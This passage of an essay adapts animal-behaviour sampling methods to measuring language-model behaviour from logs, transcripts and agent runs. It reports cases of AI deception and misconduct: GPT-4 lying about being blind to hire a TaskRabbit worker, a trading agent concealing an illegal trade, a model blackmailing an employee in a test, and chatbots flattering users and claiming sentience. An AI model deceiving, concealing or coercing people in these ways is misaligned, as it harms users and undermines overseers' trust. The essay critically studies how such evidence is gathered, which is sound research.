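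A better correction would need a separate estimate of how likely people are to post each behavior when it occurs. The company that runs the service could estimate this by searching for both behaviors in a random sample of its logs and comparing the results with public posts about the same model in the same weeks. The random sample would already show how common each behavior was, so the comparison would mainly help in interpreting posts about other models, and only if people's posting habits stayed the same.

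### Choosing among branches

Some users select much more intensively. They work with base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, and they use an interface that displays several continuations at once. The best known is socketteer's *loom*, an experimental tree-based writing interface for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It has a command that generates any chosen number of continuations, called "children", from a point in the text. In a later version, the *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, a keyboard shortcut does this at the cursor. The user reads the children, picks one and generates the next set from there.

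If a user chooses among four continuations at each of ten steps, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible paths, and the user follows one of them. The model generates only 40 continuations, and the paths through the rejected ones remain unexplored. The finished text contains the ten continuations that the user preferred to three alternatives each. If the user publishes only that text, readers cannot see the other 30.

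Choosing among continuations can make a model seem much more capable. Suppose that, as long as the story so far makes sense, each new continuation has a 70% chance of making sense too. Without selection, the probability that the story still makes sense after ten steps is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. A user who can choose among four continuations gets stuck only when all four fail, which has a probability of $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%, at each step. With selection, the story still makes sense after ten steps about 92% of the time.

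Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe this effect first-hand. They built and tested several versions of a branching interface for GPT-3 over several months, and five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it. GPT-3 could process only a limited amount of earlier text, but the users found long-range coherence surprisingly easy to maintain, largely because they could choose continuations that fitted the story. They report that some designs let a person produce coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone", without writing anything. They saw this as a drawback because they wanted writers to contribute more than choices.

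Readers who don't know that outputs were selected can credit the model with all of their quality. When a blogger published an interview with a character simulated by GPT-3, one reader found it much more cogent than they had thought GPT-3 could be, and felt misled on learning that the blogger had often generated several replies and kept the best. The blogger then posted five unselected replies to each of two prompts. Some were apt, one was just "Yes", and one was a claim that a theory was both correct and useless.

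Another commenter proposed measuring the human's share in bits, counting one bit each time the person picks one half of the possibilities over the other and none when the person tosses a coin. On that scale, a choice among four equally likely continuations counts as two bits, and ten such choices count as 20.

Software can also select outputs before a person sees them. The blog post *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* publishes the prompts and outputs of a writing experiment with a GPT-3 model, after the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested that readers should be able to tell the person's text from the model's. The listed settings include "Best of: 18", which means that OpenAI's software generated 18 candidates and returned the one whose tokens had the highest average log probability. Even a complete record of what the user saw would therefore omit 17 of every 18 candidates.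 This selection probably made the text more conventional, whereas a person looking for remarkable text selects less conventional outputs.

Choosing among branches also changes the context, because each chosen continuation becomes part of the text the model continues. After ten choices, that text may be one the model would almost never have produced by itself. Even if the user takes the eleventh continuation without looking at alternatives, it shows only what the model does in that unusual context. In the weighted sum from the previous section, it is a fair draw for estimating $p_c$, but for a context whose weight $w_c$ is tiny.

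Most people who use these interfaces don't claim to be measuring anything. Reynolds and McDonell wanted to give writers more material for their own imagination. *The Compleat Cybornaut* defends a similar practice, in which a person continuously steers a base model toward their own goal. It argues that further training restricts the model's creativity, and that the human can supply the direction the model lacks. This is a reasonable way to write or think, and it doesn't require representative results. Representativeness matters when someone presents the results as evidence of what the model is like. The online guide *loom*, for instance, introduces the interface with passages in which Loom describes itself, including "Loom is a poem, and a poem is a clone of a universe." It also links to a sped-up recording of the 45-minute session that produced them, so readers can watch the choices being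 made.

A stronger defense is that a branching interface can preserve a better record than an ordinary chat window. According to socketteer, Loom can save the whole tree to a file. If the file has all four continuations from each of ten steps, a researcher could use them to see how much the model's output varies at each point. Because Loom lets users delete and edit text, the user would need to have kept the poor continuations and marked any edits.

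The method of branching also affects how common each continuation appears. Reynolds and McDonell describe an adaptive method that keeps sampling different next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. They introduced it because the model sometimes gives one token a probability above 99%, and forcing a branch there produces nonsense. But this method gives a token with a probability of 60% the same single branch as a token with a probability of 10%. Counting branches would make the two continuations look equally common, so the researcher would have to weight each branch by its probability.

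### What ad libitum notes are good for

Altmann thought that ad libitum records could supply illustrations and help an observer plan systematic sampling, in addition to providing the ideas and rare events listed in her summary of the methods. *Sampling methods in behavior research* is stricter. It holds that ad libitum sampling does not produce valid data for analysis, but agrees that it is useful for forming and refining research questions.

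The two positions are compatible if "analysis" means estimating or comparing frequencies. A single observation can still refute a claim that something never happens. If a developer says that an agent never deletes files without permission, one complete record of the agent doing so disproves the claim, however the observer found it. The record has to be complete because a cropped one might omit the permission. Finding out whether this happens once in a hundred runs or once in a million requires a planned sample.

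### Anecdotes in research on scheming

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such cases in the study of scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that both fields relied too heavily on anecdotes.

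The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her observers recorded feats like this but did not estimate how often apt combinations would occur by chance, and she might have signed "water" and then "bird" separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace set out to document every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted almost entirely of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace began as an enthusiast but changed his mind after he had a record that included the dull signing as well.

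Summerfield and colleagues' main example from AI comes from the GPT-4 system card, a report that OpenAI published with the model. It describes how GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had to browse the web for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot check whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. Journalists and other researchers therefore saw only part of the conversation and passed it on, as users do when they repost a cropped screenshot.

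Researchers who report such cases often describe the limits of their evidence. In one study, a model managing a stock portfolio made an illegal trade and then concealed the reason for it. The researchers wrote that they were working from a single example, and offered it as an existence proof rather than an estimate of how likely the behavior was. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, warned readers that a blog post about evaluation awareness was less rigorous than its published papers. Summerfield and colleagues commend these caveats but observe that people who cite the work tend to drop them. They recommend publishing examples together with how often the behavior occurred and a clear description of the circumstances.

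A percentage can also mislead if it comes from an unusual context. In an experiment by Anthropic, a model playing a company's assistant learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and used this to blackmail him. The researchers had put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the result is therefore weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. In the weighted sum, the experiment estimates $p_c$ for a context that the researchers built to make it high, and leaves $w_c$ unknown.

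A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized studies, including the blackmail experiment, welcomed the paper and accepted much of what it says about anecdotes. But he argued that the evidence a study needs depends on its purpose. Researchers who want to know how likely a model is to misbehave need control conditions, because they can get almost any behavior by asking for it. To show that a model is capable of something, one demonstration may be enough if the behavior is too sophisticated to be an accident. Researchers trying to disprove a claim such as "this model always follows its specification" need only one counterexample. He placed the blackmail experiment in this last group, and objected that its authors had stated prominently that the setting was artificial, rather than admitting it in an appendix.

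This reply seems right about counterexamples, and it agrees with what Altmann allowed for rare events. It gives less support to a story like the one about GPT-4, because without the transcript we can't tell what the model did unprompted. He also thought it unfair to blame researchers for how journalists treat their examples, since researchers can't easily predict which ones will become famous. That is a fair point about blame, but a reader who sees only the famous examples still has an ad libitum sample.

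Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the argument that anecdotes are enough when the concern is the worst case. They compare a model to a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. The player may be cheating or may have made an honest mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which. The comparison works for scheming, which implies a purpose, but less well for harm. An agent that wipes a customer's database does the same damage whether it schemed or made a mistake, and one case is reason enough to look for the cause.

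Researchers can also look for a pattern much more easily in a model than in a tennis player, because they can rerun the saved context. If 40 of another hundred responses show the same behavior, the original was typical of the model in that context. If none do, the original may have been a rare response, and the researchers can report it as one case in 101 attempts, while making clear that they sampled the other hundred because of the first.

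## Focal sampling and the record of a whole run

Rerunning a saved conversation a hundred times shows how typical the result was for that context, but somebody picked the context because of what happened in it. In focal sampling, the observer picks an individual before seeing what it does, follows it for a set period, and records every act that appears on a prepared list, including the dull ones.

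### Following one animal

Altmann also requires the observer to log how long each sample lasted and how long the animal was in view. Suppose a baboon grooms six times in a 30-minute sample but spends ten of those minutes behind a bush. Its rate is six in 20 minutes, or 18 an hour, rather than 12.

The rule for choosing which animal to watch must not depend on what the animals are doing. The observer can use a table of random numbers, draw a fixed number of animals from each age and sex, or rotate through the whole group. Choosing the nearest animal in plain sight, or the first pair to interact, saves time but makes the choice depend on behavior. Observers who can't tell the animals apart can still pick one at random from those in view and follow it until they lose sight of it.

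An observer who has to stay with one animal can record what it does away from the others. A subordinate male who mates only where the others cannot see him would hardly appear in general field notes, but an observer assigned to him for the afternoon follows him out of their sight. Altmann thought this advantage disappears if the observer follows three animals at once, because pursuing one that wanders off usually means losing the other two. She recommended following one animal, or at most a pair such as a mother and her young infant.

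For social behavior, the observer also records what others do to the chosen animal. This record may be incomplete, because an observer watching animal A can miss a silent threat that B makes behind A's back. In that case, the observer can estimate how often B threatens A from the periods spent watching B.

Altmann concluded that focal sampling was usually the best choice, because one set of fairly unbiased records can answer questions about rates, durations, the order of acts and the animal's neighbors. Its main weakness is in measuring synchrony, because an observer watching one baboon feed records little about whether the rest of the troop is feeding too, except perhaps the animals beside it.

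### Fatigue and stopping rules

The observer's attention limits how long a sample can last. In one baboon study, the Altmanns tried to record who did what to whom and in what order, using about five dozen categories of social behavior. They also tried to record most nonsocial behavior, durations and time out of view. Even with two observers, one 15-minute sample an hour was close to their limit. In a later study, two observers took a 40-minute sample, rested for ten minutes, swapped roles and took another. They collected extensive data on neighbors and social interactions, but gave up recording complete sequences and most durations.

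A 15-minute sample cannot contain a whole 20-minute bout of grooming, so questions about durations and long sequences need longer sessions. For rates alone, the length of each session doesn't matter in theory, as long as the total time the animals are in view is enough to catch the rarest behavior under study.

Altmann usually preferred to fix the length of a focal sample beforehand. She allowed observers to stop after a set number of occurrences of a behavior instead, which guarantees a large enough sample, but only if they chose a few explicit questions in advance and added none later.

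Stopping when something interesting happens can distort a rate in either direction. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its turns in half of its conversations and in 2% of its turns in the other half, and each turn is independent of the last. Someone who reads the same number of turns from every conversation will find flattery in about 11% of them. Someone who stops at the first flattering turn will read an average of five turns per conversation in the first group and 50 in the second. Pooling these turns gives a rate of two in 55, or 3.6%, which is too low. Averaging the rates of individual conversations gives about 24%, which is too high because a conversation that opens with flattery counts as 100% flattery.

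### Reading a run from beginning to end

For a language model, the observer draws runs at random from a complete list, decides in advance how much of each to read, and reads that whole portion. The observer can stop to take notes without missing anything, so fatigue limits how much they read more than how much detail they record. They can also reread the same log for a behavior they ignored the first time.

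Any part of a run missing from the log is equivalent to time when an animal is out of view. Some services hide a model's written reasoning or show only a summary, some logs omit tool results, and long logs are sometimes cut short. The gaps can differ between behaviors. Suppose an observer plans to read 40 turns from each of 20 runs, but some conversations end early and only 620 turns exist. The log includes the reasoning for 500 of them. If 31 responses flatter the user, the rate is 31 in 620, or 5%. If the model's reasoning mentions being tested in ten turns, the rate is ten in 500, or 2%, and dividing by 620 would understate it. Even the 2% is reliable only if the missing reasoning resembles the rest, which it may not if the service hides reasoning selectively.

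With live users, the observer controls how much to read but not when the conversation ends. If annoyed users leave early, the responses at turn 30 come only from conversations with users who were content to stay. A rise in flattery between turn 1 and turn 30 could then mean that the model became more flattering as conversations went on, or that users who dislike flattery had left. The observer can separate these explanations by comparing early and late turns within the conversations that lasted.

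A focal record of one run also reveals little about synchrony between runs. If a company changes its system prompt and thousands of conversations become more flattering at once, someone reading just one of them sees only that the model became more flattering around turn 12.

### Thirteen runs on an island

The island study, *Is this machine playing?*, is close to a focal study. In each of the 13 runs of 30 hours in its main experiment, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent was alone on an island with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire. The agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could walk, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The software put the objects back at each hourly reset, but the agent kept its files, including a diary and a document for knowledge and techniques.

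The researchers had Opus 4.7 itself label the transcripts from their list of 25 activities in five categories: building, ground patterns, sports, climbing and experiments. The labeler read each hour's reasoning, actions, observations and file edits, then divided the hour into consecutive spans of at least five minutes with one label each. It could also label a span as work on files, rest or a failure of the company's service. The agents received a warning five minutes before each reset, and the researchers instructed the labeler to ignore everything after it, so the labels cover at most 27.5 of the 30 hours. The exclusion makes sense because the warning included an instruction to update their files.

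All five categories recurred across runs, but what each agent did over its run differed widely. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, one in hour 2 and another only in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten blocks high. Twelve recorded a technique for jumping onto platforms, and the one that didn't, agent 12, never stood on a raised platform. It had noted as "verified" that a jump lifted it only about 0.02 meters, and it told itself not to waste time on climbing. Instead, in each of 25 consecutive hours, it laid out a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

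Agent 12's note probably explains much of this. When the researchers erased a false belief about stacking from agent 7's files, its towers got taller, so a written mistake can affect what an agent does many hours later. But they edited the files of only three agents, not including agent 12. Whether or not the note is the cause, the 25 drawings reflect agent 12's habit in a single run and are not 25 independent signs that Opus 4.7 likes to draw.

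The researchers also had the model search the agents' final memory files for activities. Those files resemble ad libitum notes, except that the subject takes them. Agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles and that both had stayed in the air. It then tried a longer test and counted 50 cycles in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. It worked out that it had been catching the blocks just after letting go, and added a correction. If it had not noticed the mistake, a reader of the memory file would have believed the claim unless they checked the times in the full log.

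Observation time matters when comparing models. Six of the 13 Opus agents discovered that a thrown object inherits some of the thrower's motion, three of them within the first ten hours. None of the 26 agents running the smaller models Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did, but they had only ten hours on the island. When the researchers had a model score the runs for signs of play, they cut the Opus runs to their first ten hours, and Opus still scored about five times as high as Haiku. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 had the full 30 hours and took up a much narrower range of activities than the Opus agents. They also ran in different coding software, so the difference may not be due to the models alone.

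### What the setup and the labeler contributed

The researchers ran five more Opus agents with a much shorter prompt and without the file that described the agents as curious and easily bored, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the file was not necessary for the behavior. But the memory templates stayed in place, and one of them had a place for the agent to list hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them. Such a template may well lead an agent to start doing experiments.

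The hourly resets may matter more. The researchers introduced them because, without them, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The paper's conclusion that the agents did not simply wait is therefore based on 30 one-hour runs that shared a set of notes. The record doesn't show what the same model would do in one unbroken stretch, though the earlier trials suggest that it would do less.

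Opus 4.7 labeled its own transcripts, which adds further uncertainty. When automatically prompted to continue, agents sometimes replied with only a period, again and again, and took no action in the world. The timelines show this as rest, partly because the agents often described it as a deliberate break, but an idle loop could look much the same. The labeler was told to check that spans did not overlap and that each label was on the list, but these checks would not catch a wrong label. Each span also lasts at least five minutes, so a brief act is recorded as part of whatever surrounded it.

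*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) shows how much the choice of labeler can matter. Six models rated 18 agent histories for signs of conscious experience on a ten-point scale. The same history could score 1 with one model and 9 with another, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. Bowling is much easier to recognize than experience, so this doesn't discredit the island labels, but it is a reason to have a different model and a person label some of the same hours.

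The histories came from an experiment with no simulated world. Szeider told agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted, gave them a memory and a way to message a human operator, and ended every run after ten cycles. Six models had three runs each. In seven runs, the agent took up a project, such as designing an algorithm. In four it experimented on its own thinking, and in seven it reflected philosophically on its nature. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 took up projects in all their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical reflection in all of its runs.

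Szeider calls this consistency deterministic, which is too strong for three runs. A model that turned philosophical in 70% of its runs would still do so in all three about a third of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.34$). Every model also ran at a temperature between 0 and 0.2, which reduces variation. The operator had some part in the runs too. The Opus agents sent an average of 7.7 messages per run, compared with 0.7 for o3, and one of them began reflecting on finitude after the operator mentioned being mortal. The record of a run should therefore include the operator's replies, just as a focal record of a baboon includes the threats it receives.

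### Sequence sampling and long conversations

Some questions are about a whole interaction rather than one participant. In an example from Altmann, monkey A attacks B, B turns on C, and C gets help from D. An observer assigned to A would lose track of this as soon as A walked away. In sequence sampling, the observer starts when an interaction begins and records the acts in order until it ends, whoever joins or leaves. The observer also records a lot of social behavior per hour, because they move on to the next interaction instead of staying with a sleeping animal.

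The difficulty is deciding where a sequence starts and stops. A play group can split in two, or one animal can carry a quarrel into another group. Hazlett and Bossert, who used the method on crabs, recorded only encounters between two crabs and discarded any that a third interrupted. The same problem arises when one language-model agent passes a false claim to two others and a fourth merges their reports. The observer needs a rule for such branches before reading the log. Beginnings are easier to find in a log because the reader can go back, whereas a field observer has to anticipate an interaction to catch its first act.

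How the observer picks sequences affects which ones they see. Altmann at first thought that the method always favored long sequences, then realized that this depends on the selection rule. If the observer picks at random from sequences already under way, the probability of picking one of length $d$ is

$$P(d) = \frac{d\,f_d}{\sum_k k\,f_k},$$

where $f_d$ is the number of sequences of that length. If the observer picks at random from the beginnings of sequences, the probability is just the share of sequences that have that length.

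If 90 of 100 conversations have two turns each and the other ten have 82 each, the short ones contain 180 turns in total and the long ones 820. A turn drawn at random then comes from a long conversation 82% of the time, although only 10% of the conversations are long. The average conversation length is ten turns when conversations are drawn at random, and nearly 68 when turns are drawn at random and the conversation containing each one is counted.

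Suppose the model flatters in 5% of turns in short conversations and 25% in long ones. Drawing turns at random gives a rate of $0.18 \times 5\% + 0.82 \times 25\% = 21.4\%$. Drawing conversations at random and averaging their rates gives $0.90 \times 5\% + 0.10 \times 25\% = 7\%$. The first figure describes the model's output and the second describes a typical conversation, so both are correct unless someone presents one as the other. An observer who drew turns can also recover the mix of conversations by dividing the number of turns from each kind of conversation by its length. Of 100 random turns, about 18 come from short conversations of 2 turns and 82 from long ones of 82 turns, so the ratio of short to long conversations is $18/2$ to $82/82$, or nine to one.

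In the island study, a model searched 23 of the 30-hour runs and found 682 episodes of play, of which 162, or 24%, extended over more than one hour. Counting each episode once for every hour in which it occurred gives a total of at least 844. The longer episodes contribute at least 324 of these, because each occurred in at least two hours. If someone opened the logs at random hours and listed the play in progress, at least 38% of the entries would therefore come from the longer episodes.

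### Following users over months

The same bias arises when researchers study people who use a model repeatedly. A person with 50 conversations is 50 times as likely to turn up in a random sample of conversations as a person with one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses two samples of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs that make this bias visible. For one, researchers drew about 1,000 conversations at random from each day between April and September 2024, for a total of 175,061. For the other, they took the complete histories of users from three groups, who had been active on up to 10 days, 11 to 25 days, or 26 or more days.

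The random conversations describe what the service handles on a typical day. The complete histories are focal samples of individual users and can show how their habits change. To observe each user from the start, the researchers excluded anyone who had appeared in the logs during the previous three months. This will have let in some people returning after a long break, so a few of the conversations treated as a user's first probably came later.

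*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines change over time in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Most of its analyses use 2,032 core users, who used the chatbot steadily over a long period and had 59,017 sessions in total, or about 29 each. It also leaves out people with three sessions or fewer. This choice is sensible because studying gradual change requires long histories, but the core group provides little evidence about people who tried the chatbot, disliked it and left. The researchers used the wider population to compare groups of users.

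A selection rule can also depend on the outcome. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no sign of delusions. There were too many messages to read by hand, so the researchers used a model to label them with 28 codes. On a sample of 560 human annotations, the model's labels agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with each other's (0.57 against 0.61, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement). But the model labeled each message using only the three before it as context, so its labels could not capture changes over hundreds of messages.

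In these logs, the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The researchers chose people whose conversations had gone badly, so this figure describes such conversations and can't be generalized to all users. Earlier press reports could describe these conversations only through excerpts. Length bias applies within the logs too. Conversations tended to continue much longer after a declaration of romantic interest, so sampling messages at random would select these conversations more often than sampling conversations at random. Moore and colleagues leave open whether the romance prolonged the conversations or resulted from people's heavy use.

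*DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to test newer models. The researchers selected 677 conversation histories in which particular behaviors occurred, gave them to each model and recorded how it responded. This behavior-dependent starting rule suits the purpose because every model faces the same contexts, and the researchers can compare its responses with the original chatbot's. They found that current models still show behavior typical of such spirals. Like the blackmail experiment, the test does not measure how common these contexts are in ordinary use.

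## Scan sampling and the brief look at many conversations

To find out how common a behavior is, an observer can look briefly at many individuals instead of following a few for a long time. In instantaneous sampling, the observer records what one individual is doing at moments fixed in advance, such as the start of every minute. In scan sampling, the observer does this for every visible member of a group in quick succession, so each scan comes close to a snapshot of the whole group. Repeated scans show how the group divides its time and whether its members tend to do the same thing at once. Altmann thought it almost impossible to get data on such synchrony by most other methods.

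A scan is a snapshot only if it is quick. The Altmanns took 45 to 60 seconds to scan about 40 baboons, little more than a second for each. Stuart Altmann took three to seven minutes to record the subgroups in herds of up to 425 gelada monkeys. If something alarmed a herd halfway through a seven-minute scan, the notes would show some animals feeding and others fleeing, although the two never happened at the same time. A census is also a kind of scan, but the observer can take longer because an animal's age class won't change during the count.

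The need for speed also limits what the observer can record. Altmann recommended using a few categories that are easy to tell apart. These are usually nonsocial behaviors, with all social activity grouped into one or a few categories. In one second an observer can see that a baboon is walking toward another, but perhaps not whether the approach is friendly.

### From a share of samples to a share of time

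If a baboon feeds for 24 minutes of an hour, a moment picked at random has a 40% chance of falling while it feeds. In general, let $x(t)$ be 1 while the behavior is in progress and 0 otherwise. The share of time $p$ over a period of length $T$, and its estimate from $n$ sampled moments $t_1, \dots, t_n$, are

$$p = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T x(t)\,dt, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x(t_k).$$

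If each moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, each $x(t_k)$ has expected value $p$, and so does $\hat{p}$. Evenly spaced moments work too if the starting point is random. But if an observer always starts on the hour at a zoo where the keepers bring food on the hour, the estimate can be misleading.

For independent samples, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 5 percentage points for 100 samples of a behavior that takes up 40% of the time. Samples a minute apart are usually less informative than independent ones, because a baboon that is feeding now will probably still be feeding in a minute.

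The simulation by Brereton and colleagues shows that the estimates are unbiased but scattered. For a behavior that took up a third of the time, the average error was under one percentage point with samples every 5 or 50 seconds. Individual errors varied more, with 95% falling within about 4 points at 5 seconds and about 12 points at 50 seconds. For a behavior that took up only 0.3% of the time, sampled every 500 seconds, the average estimate was still nearly right, but individual estimates ranged from zero to about 12%. An observer with a single set of notes would have either missed the behavior or greatly overstated it.

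Instantaneous samples say nothing about how often a behavior starts, unless the observer makes further assumptions. The baboon that feeds for 24 minutes may do so in one bout or in 48 bouts of half a minute, and the expected share of samples is 40% either way. Altmann allowed one crude inference, which is that the number of times consecutive samples differ is a lower limit on the number of changes. To estimate a rate, the observer also needs the average length of a bout, $\bar{d}$. Over a long period, the number of bouts per unit of time is then

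$$r = \frac{p}{\bar{d}}.$$

A behavior that takes up 40% of the time occurs four times an hour if its bouts average six minutes, and 48 times if they average half a minute. The observer could find the bout lengths by sampling so often that the behavior can change at most once between samples, but Altmann pointed out that this is usually no easier than focal sampling and provides less information.

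### Looks of unequal length

Observers need some time to see what an animal is doing, and Altmann insisted that they spend the same brief time on each animal. Otherwise, she wrote, a scan is equivalent to a series of short focal samples "of variable and unknown durations". None of the scan studies she cited reported how long observers spent on each animal.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Take an act that lasts $d$ seconds and an observer who watches each animal for $s$ seconds, marking the act as present if any part of it falls within the look. If we count in whole seconds, the act can start at $d+s-1$ different seconds and still overlap the look. As long as acts are too far apart for one look to catch two of them, the expected share of looks with a mark is

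$$p \times \frac{d+s-1}{d}.$$

A one-second look gives the correct share. If a scratch lasts three seconds, a three-second look inflates the share by two thirds, and an 11-second look makes it more than four times the correct value. For a minute of grooming, a three-second look adds only about 3%. An observer who looks at each male for 11 seconds and each female for one would therefore record far more scratching in males, even if the sexes scratch equally.

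### Scans and focal samples of simulated behavior

Field workers seldom know what their animals really did, so they cannot easily tell which sampling method is more accurate. Mielke, Testard and colleagues, in *Observation methods in animal behaviour*, avoided this problem by simulating the animals. They simulated groups of 10 to 100 animals over studies of 30 to 180 days, with acts placed at random times in each seven-hour day. Each animal averaged between 1 and 50 acts a day, and all acts in a given simulation had the same length, between one second and ten minutes.

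The simulated observer then sampled this behavior in both ways. In focal sampling, it followed randomly chosen animals for 5 to 60 minutes each. In scan sampling, it checked all visible animals every 1 to 60 minutes and spent 1 to 11 seconds on each. Two other settings controlled how much of the group was in view and how likely the observer was to notice an act by a visible animal. Mielke and colleagues drew 65,620 combinations of settings at random and ran each ten times.

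They compared the estimated share of time for each animal with the true share, using two measures. If $y$ is the true share and $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_n$ are the estimates from repeated runs, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the measures are

$$\text{error} = \frac{100}{y}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_k - y)^2}, \qquad \text{variation} = 100\,\frac{\sigma}{\mu}.$$

The error measures how far the estimates are from the true value, as a percentage of that value, and the variation measures how much the estimates differ from run to run. A method that misses the behavior every time has an error of 100% and no variation. The lack of variation would look like perfect precision, so the researchers left such cases out of the variation measure.

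Across all settings, the error was about 55% for focal sampling and 64% for scans, and the variation was about 35% and 34%. Neither method did well on average, because many settings combined rare acts with poor visibility. These averages also hide large differences between settings:

| Setting | Focal sampling | Scan sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Longer acts | Better | Much better |
| More frequent acts | Better | Better |
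| Larger group | Worse | No direct effect |
| More of the group in view | Little effect | Better |
| Acts easier to notice | Much better | Better |

Which method was more accurate depended most on the length of the act. For acts shorter than 23 seconds, focal sampling was more accurate in 78% of cases. For longer acts, scans were more accurate in 63% of cases if the observer noticed at least a quarter of the acts. Group size matters to focal sampling because the observer has to divide the same hours among more animals. For one-minute acts that each animal performed ten times a day, the two methods were about equally accurate in a group of 15, and scans were clearly more accurate in a group of 90.

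Scans often overestimated short acts. Mielke and colleagues attribute this to treating a brief act as if it had filled the whole interval between scans. But in their simulation a scan scored "yes" if the act occurred at any point while the observer was watching that animal, so the formula for long looks offers a more direct explanation. In one test case, acts and looks each lasted three seconds, and the observer had a 90% chance of noticing an act. The formula predicts that scans will find $0.9 \times 5/3 = 1.5$ times the true share and focal samples 0.9 times. When the observer notices only 30% of acts, the predictions are 0.5 and 0.3, so scans should be closer to the truth. The simulation showed the same reversal, which suggests that missed acts partly offset the overestimate from long looks.

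The comparison therefore partly tests long looks rather than the instantaneous look that Altmann described. A one-second look would remove the overestimate, but it would still miss most short acts, and the estimates would still vary widely.

The simulation also made every act independent of the others, so it hardly mattered whether a focal sample lasted 5 minutes or 60. In real animals, acts often come in bursts, and a short focal sample may catch only a burst or only a lull. The two methods also ranked the same simulated animals quite differently, with a median correlation of 0.18, so a difference between two published studies may come from the methods rather than the animals. Mielke and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in August 2025, before peer review, and describe it as a general guide that needs checking against field data.

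### Zebras and giraffes in Kenya

A field comparison also found that scans tend to miss brief acts. In *KABR-TOOLS*, Kline, Kholiavchenko and colleagues (2025) had one team scan a group every two minutes while another followed a single animal in it for ten minutes. They held six paired sessions in Kenya, two each with plains zebras, Grevy's zebras and reticulated giraffes. (Their summary of the dataset lists eight sessions, but the statistical test uses six pairs.) Focal sampling recorded an average of 6.2 categories of behavior per session, compared with 3.1 for scans. The scans often missed trotting, self-grooming and fighting.

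This is good evidence that scans miss brief behavior, but it doesn't show that they misjudge how animals divide their time. A ten-minute session allows only five or six scans, so the scan record includes each animal at only that many moments, while the focal record includes up to 600 seconds per animal. The two methods agreed better on common behaviors. The teams also picked focal animals that were easy to see and recognize, so their focal samples may not represent the herd either.

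The same project filmed herds from a drone, and annotators labeled each animal's behavior frame by frame. The footage let them treat every animal in view as a focal animal, but labeling ten minutes of three animals took about 45 minutes. A program trained to do the labeling made it possible to cover many animals continuously. It scored 91% on the three most common behaviors but only 50% on the rare ones, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

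### One response from each conversation

To scan a language model's logs, a researcher draws conversations at random from a complete list and takes one response or excerpt from each, using a rule fixed before reading. The rule might select a random turn or 200 tokens from a random point. The researcher then assigns each one to one of a few states, such as answering, correcting, refusing or praising.

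Scoring excerpts of equal length serves the same purpose as watching each baboon for the same length of time. If the researcher instead marks flattery anywhere in a response, a model that writes long responses has more chances to be marked. The researcher will often need to read the earlier turns to understand an excerpt, since "You're right, I was too harsh" could be a fair correction or an attempt to please, but can still score only the excerpt.

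Taking one response per conversation suits a claim about the typical conversation. To make a claim about everything the model writes, the researcher has to weight each sampled response by the number of responses in its conversation.

The main advantage of scanning real conversations is that contexts appear about as often as they do in use. In a random scan of 10,000 responses by the invented model A, about 620 would contain flattery, so the researcher gets the overall rate of 6.2% without estimating the weights $w_c$ separately.

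The researcher can also divide the sample by language, type of user or time of day, but some groups soon become too small for precise estimates. If 1% of the 10,000 responses are in Icelandic and 6 of those 100 flatter, the margin of error is nearly 5 percentage points. The researcher should then draw extra Icelandic conversations and reduce their weight in the overall figure. To follow changes over time, the researcher can repeat the scan, as the Copilot study did by drawing about 1,000 conversations from each day.

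A scan can't show how one conversation changes. A model that flatters in 10% of responses throughout and a model whose rate climbs steadily from 0% to 20% over a conversation can have the same overall rate. If the researcher records the turn number, the scan will show more flattery at late turns for the second model. But this rise could also occur because users who dislike flattery left early, and ruling that out requires comparing early and late turns of the same conversations.

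A response read in isolation also doesn't show what led to it. If a researcher finds a model claiming to be conscious during a scan, the user may have asked it to play a character 30 turns earlier. Reading the whole conversation would show whether that happened, but it would turn a quick scan into a focal study.

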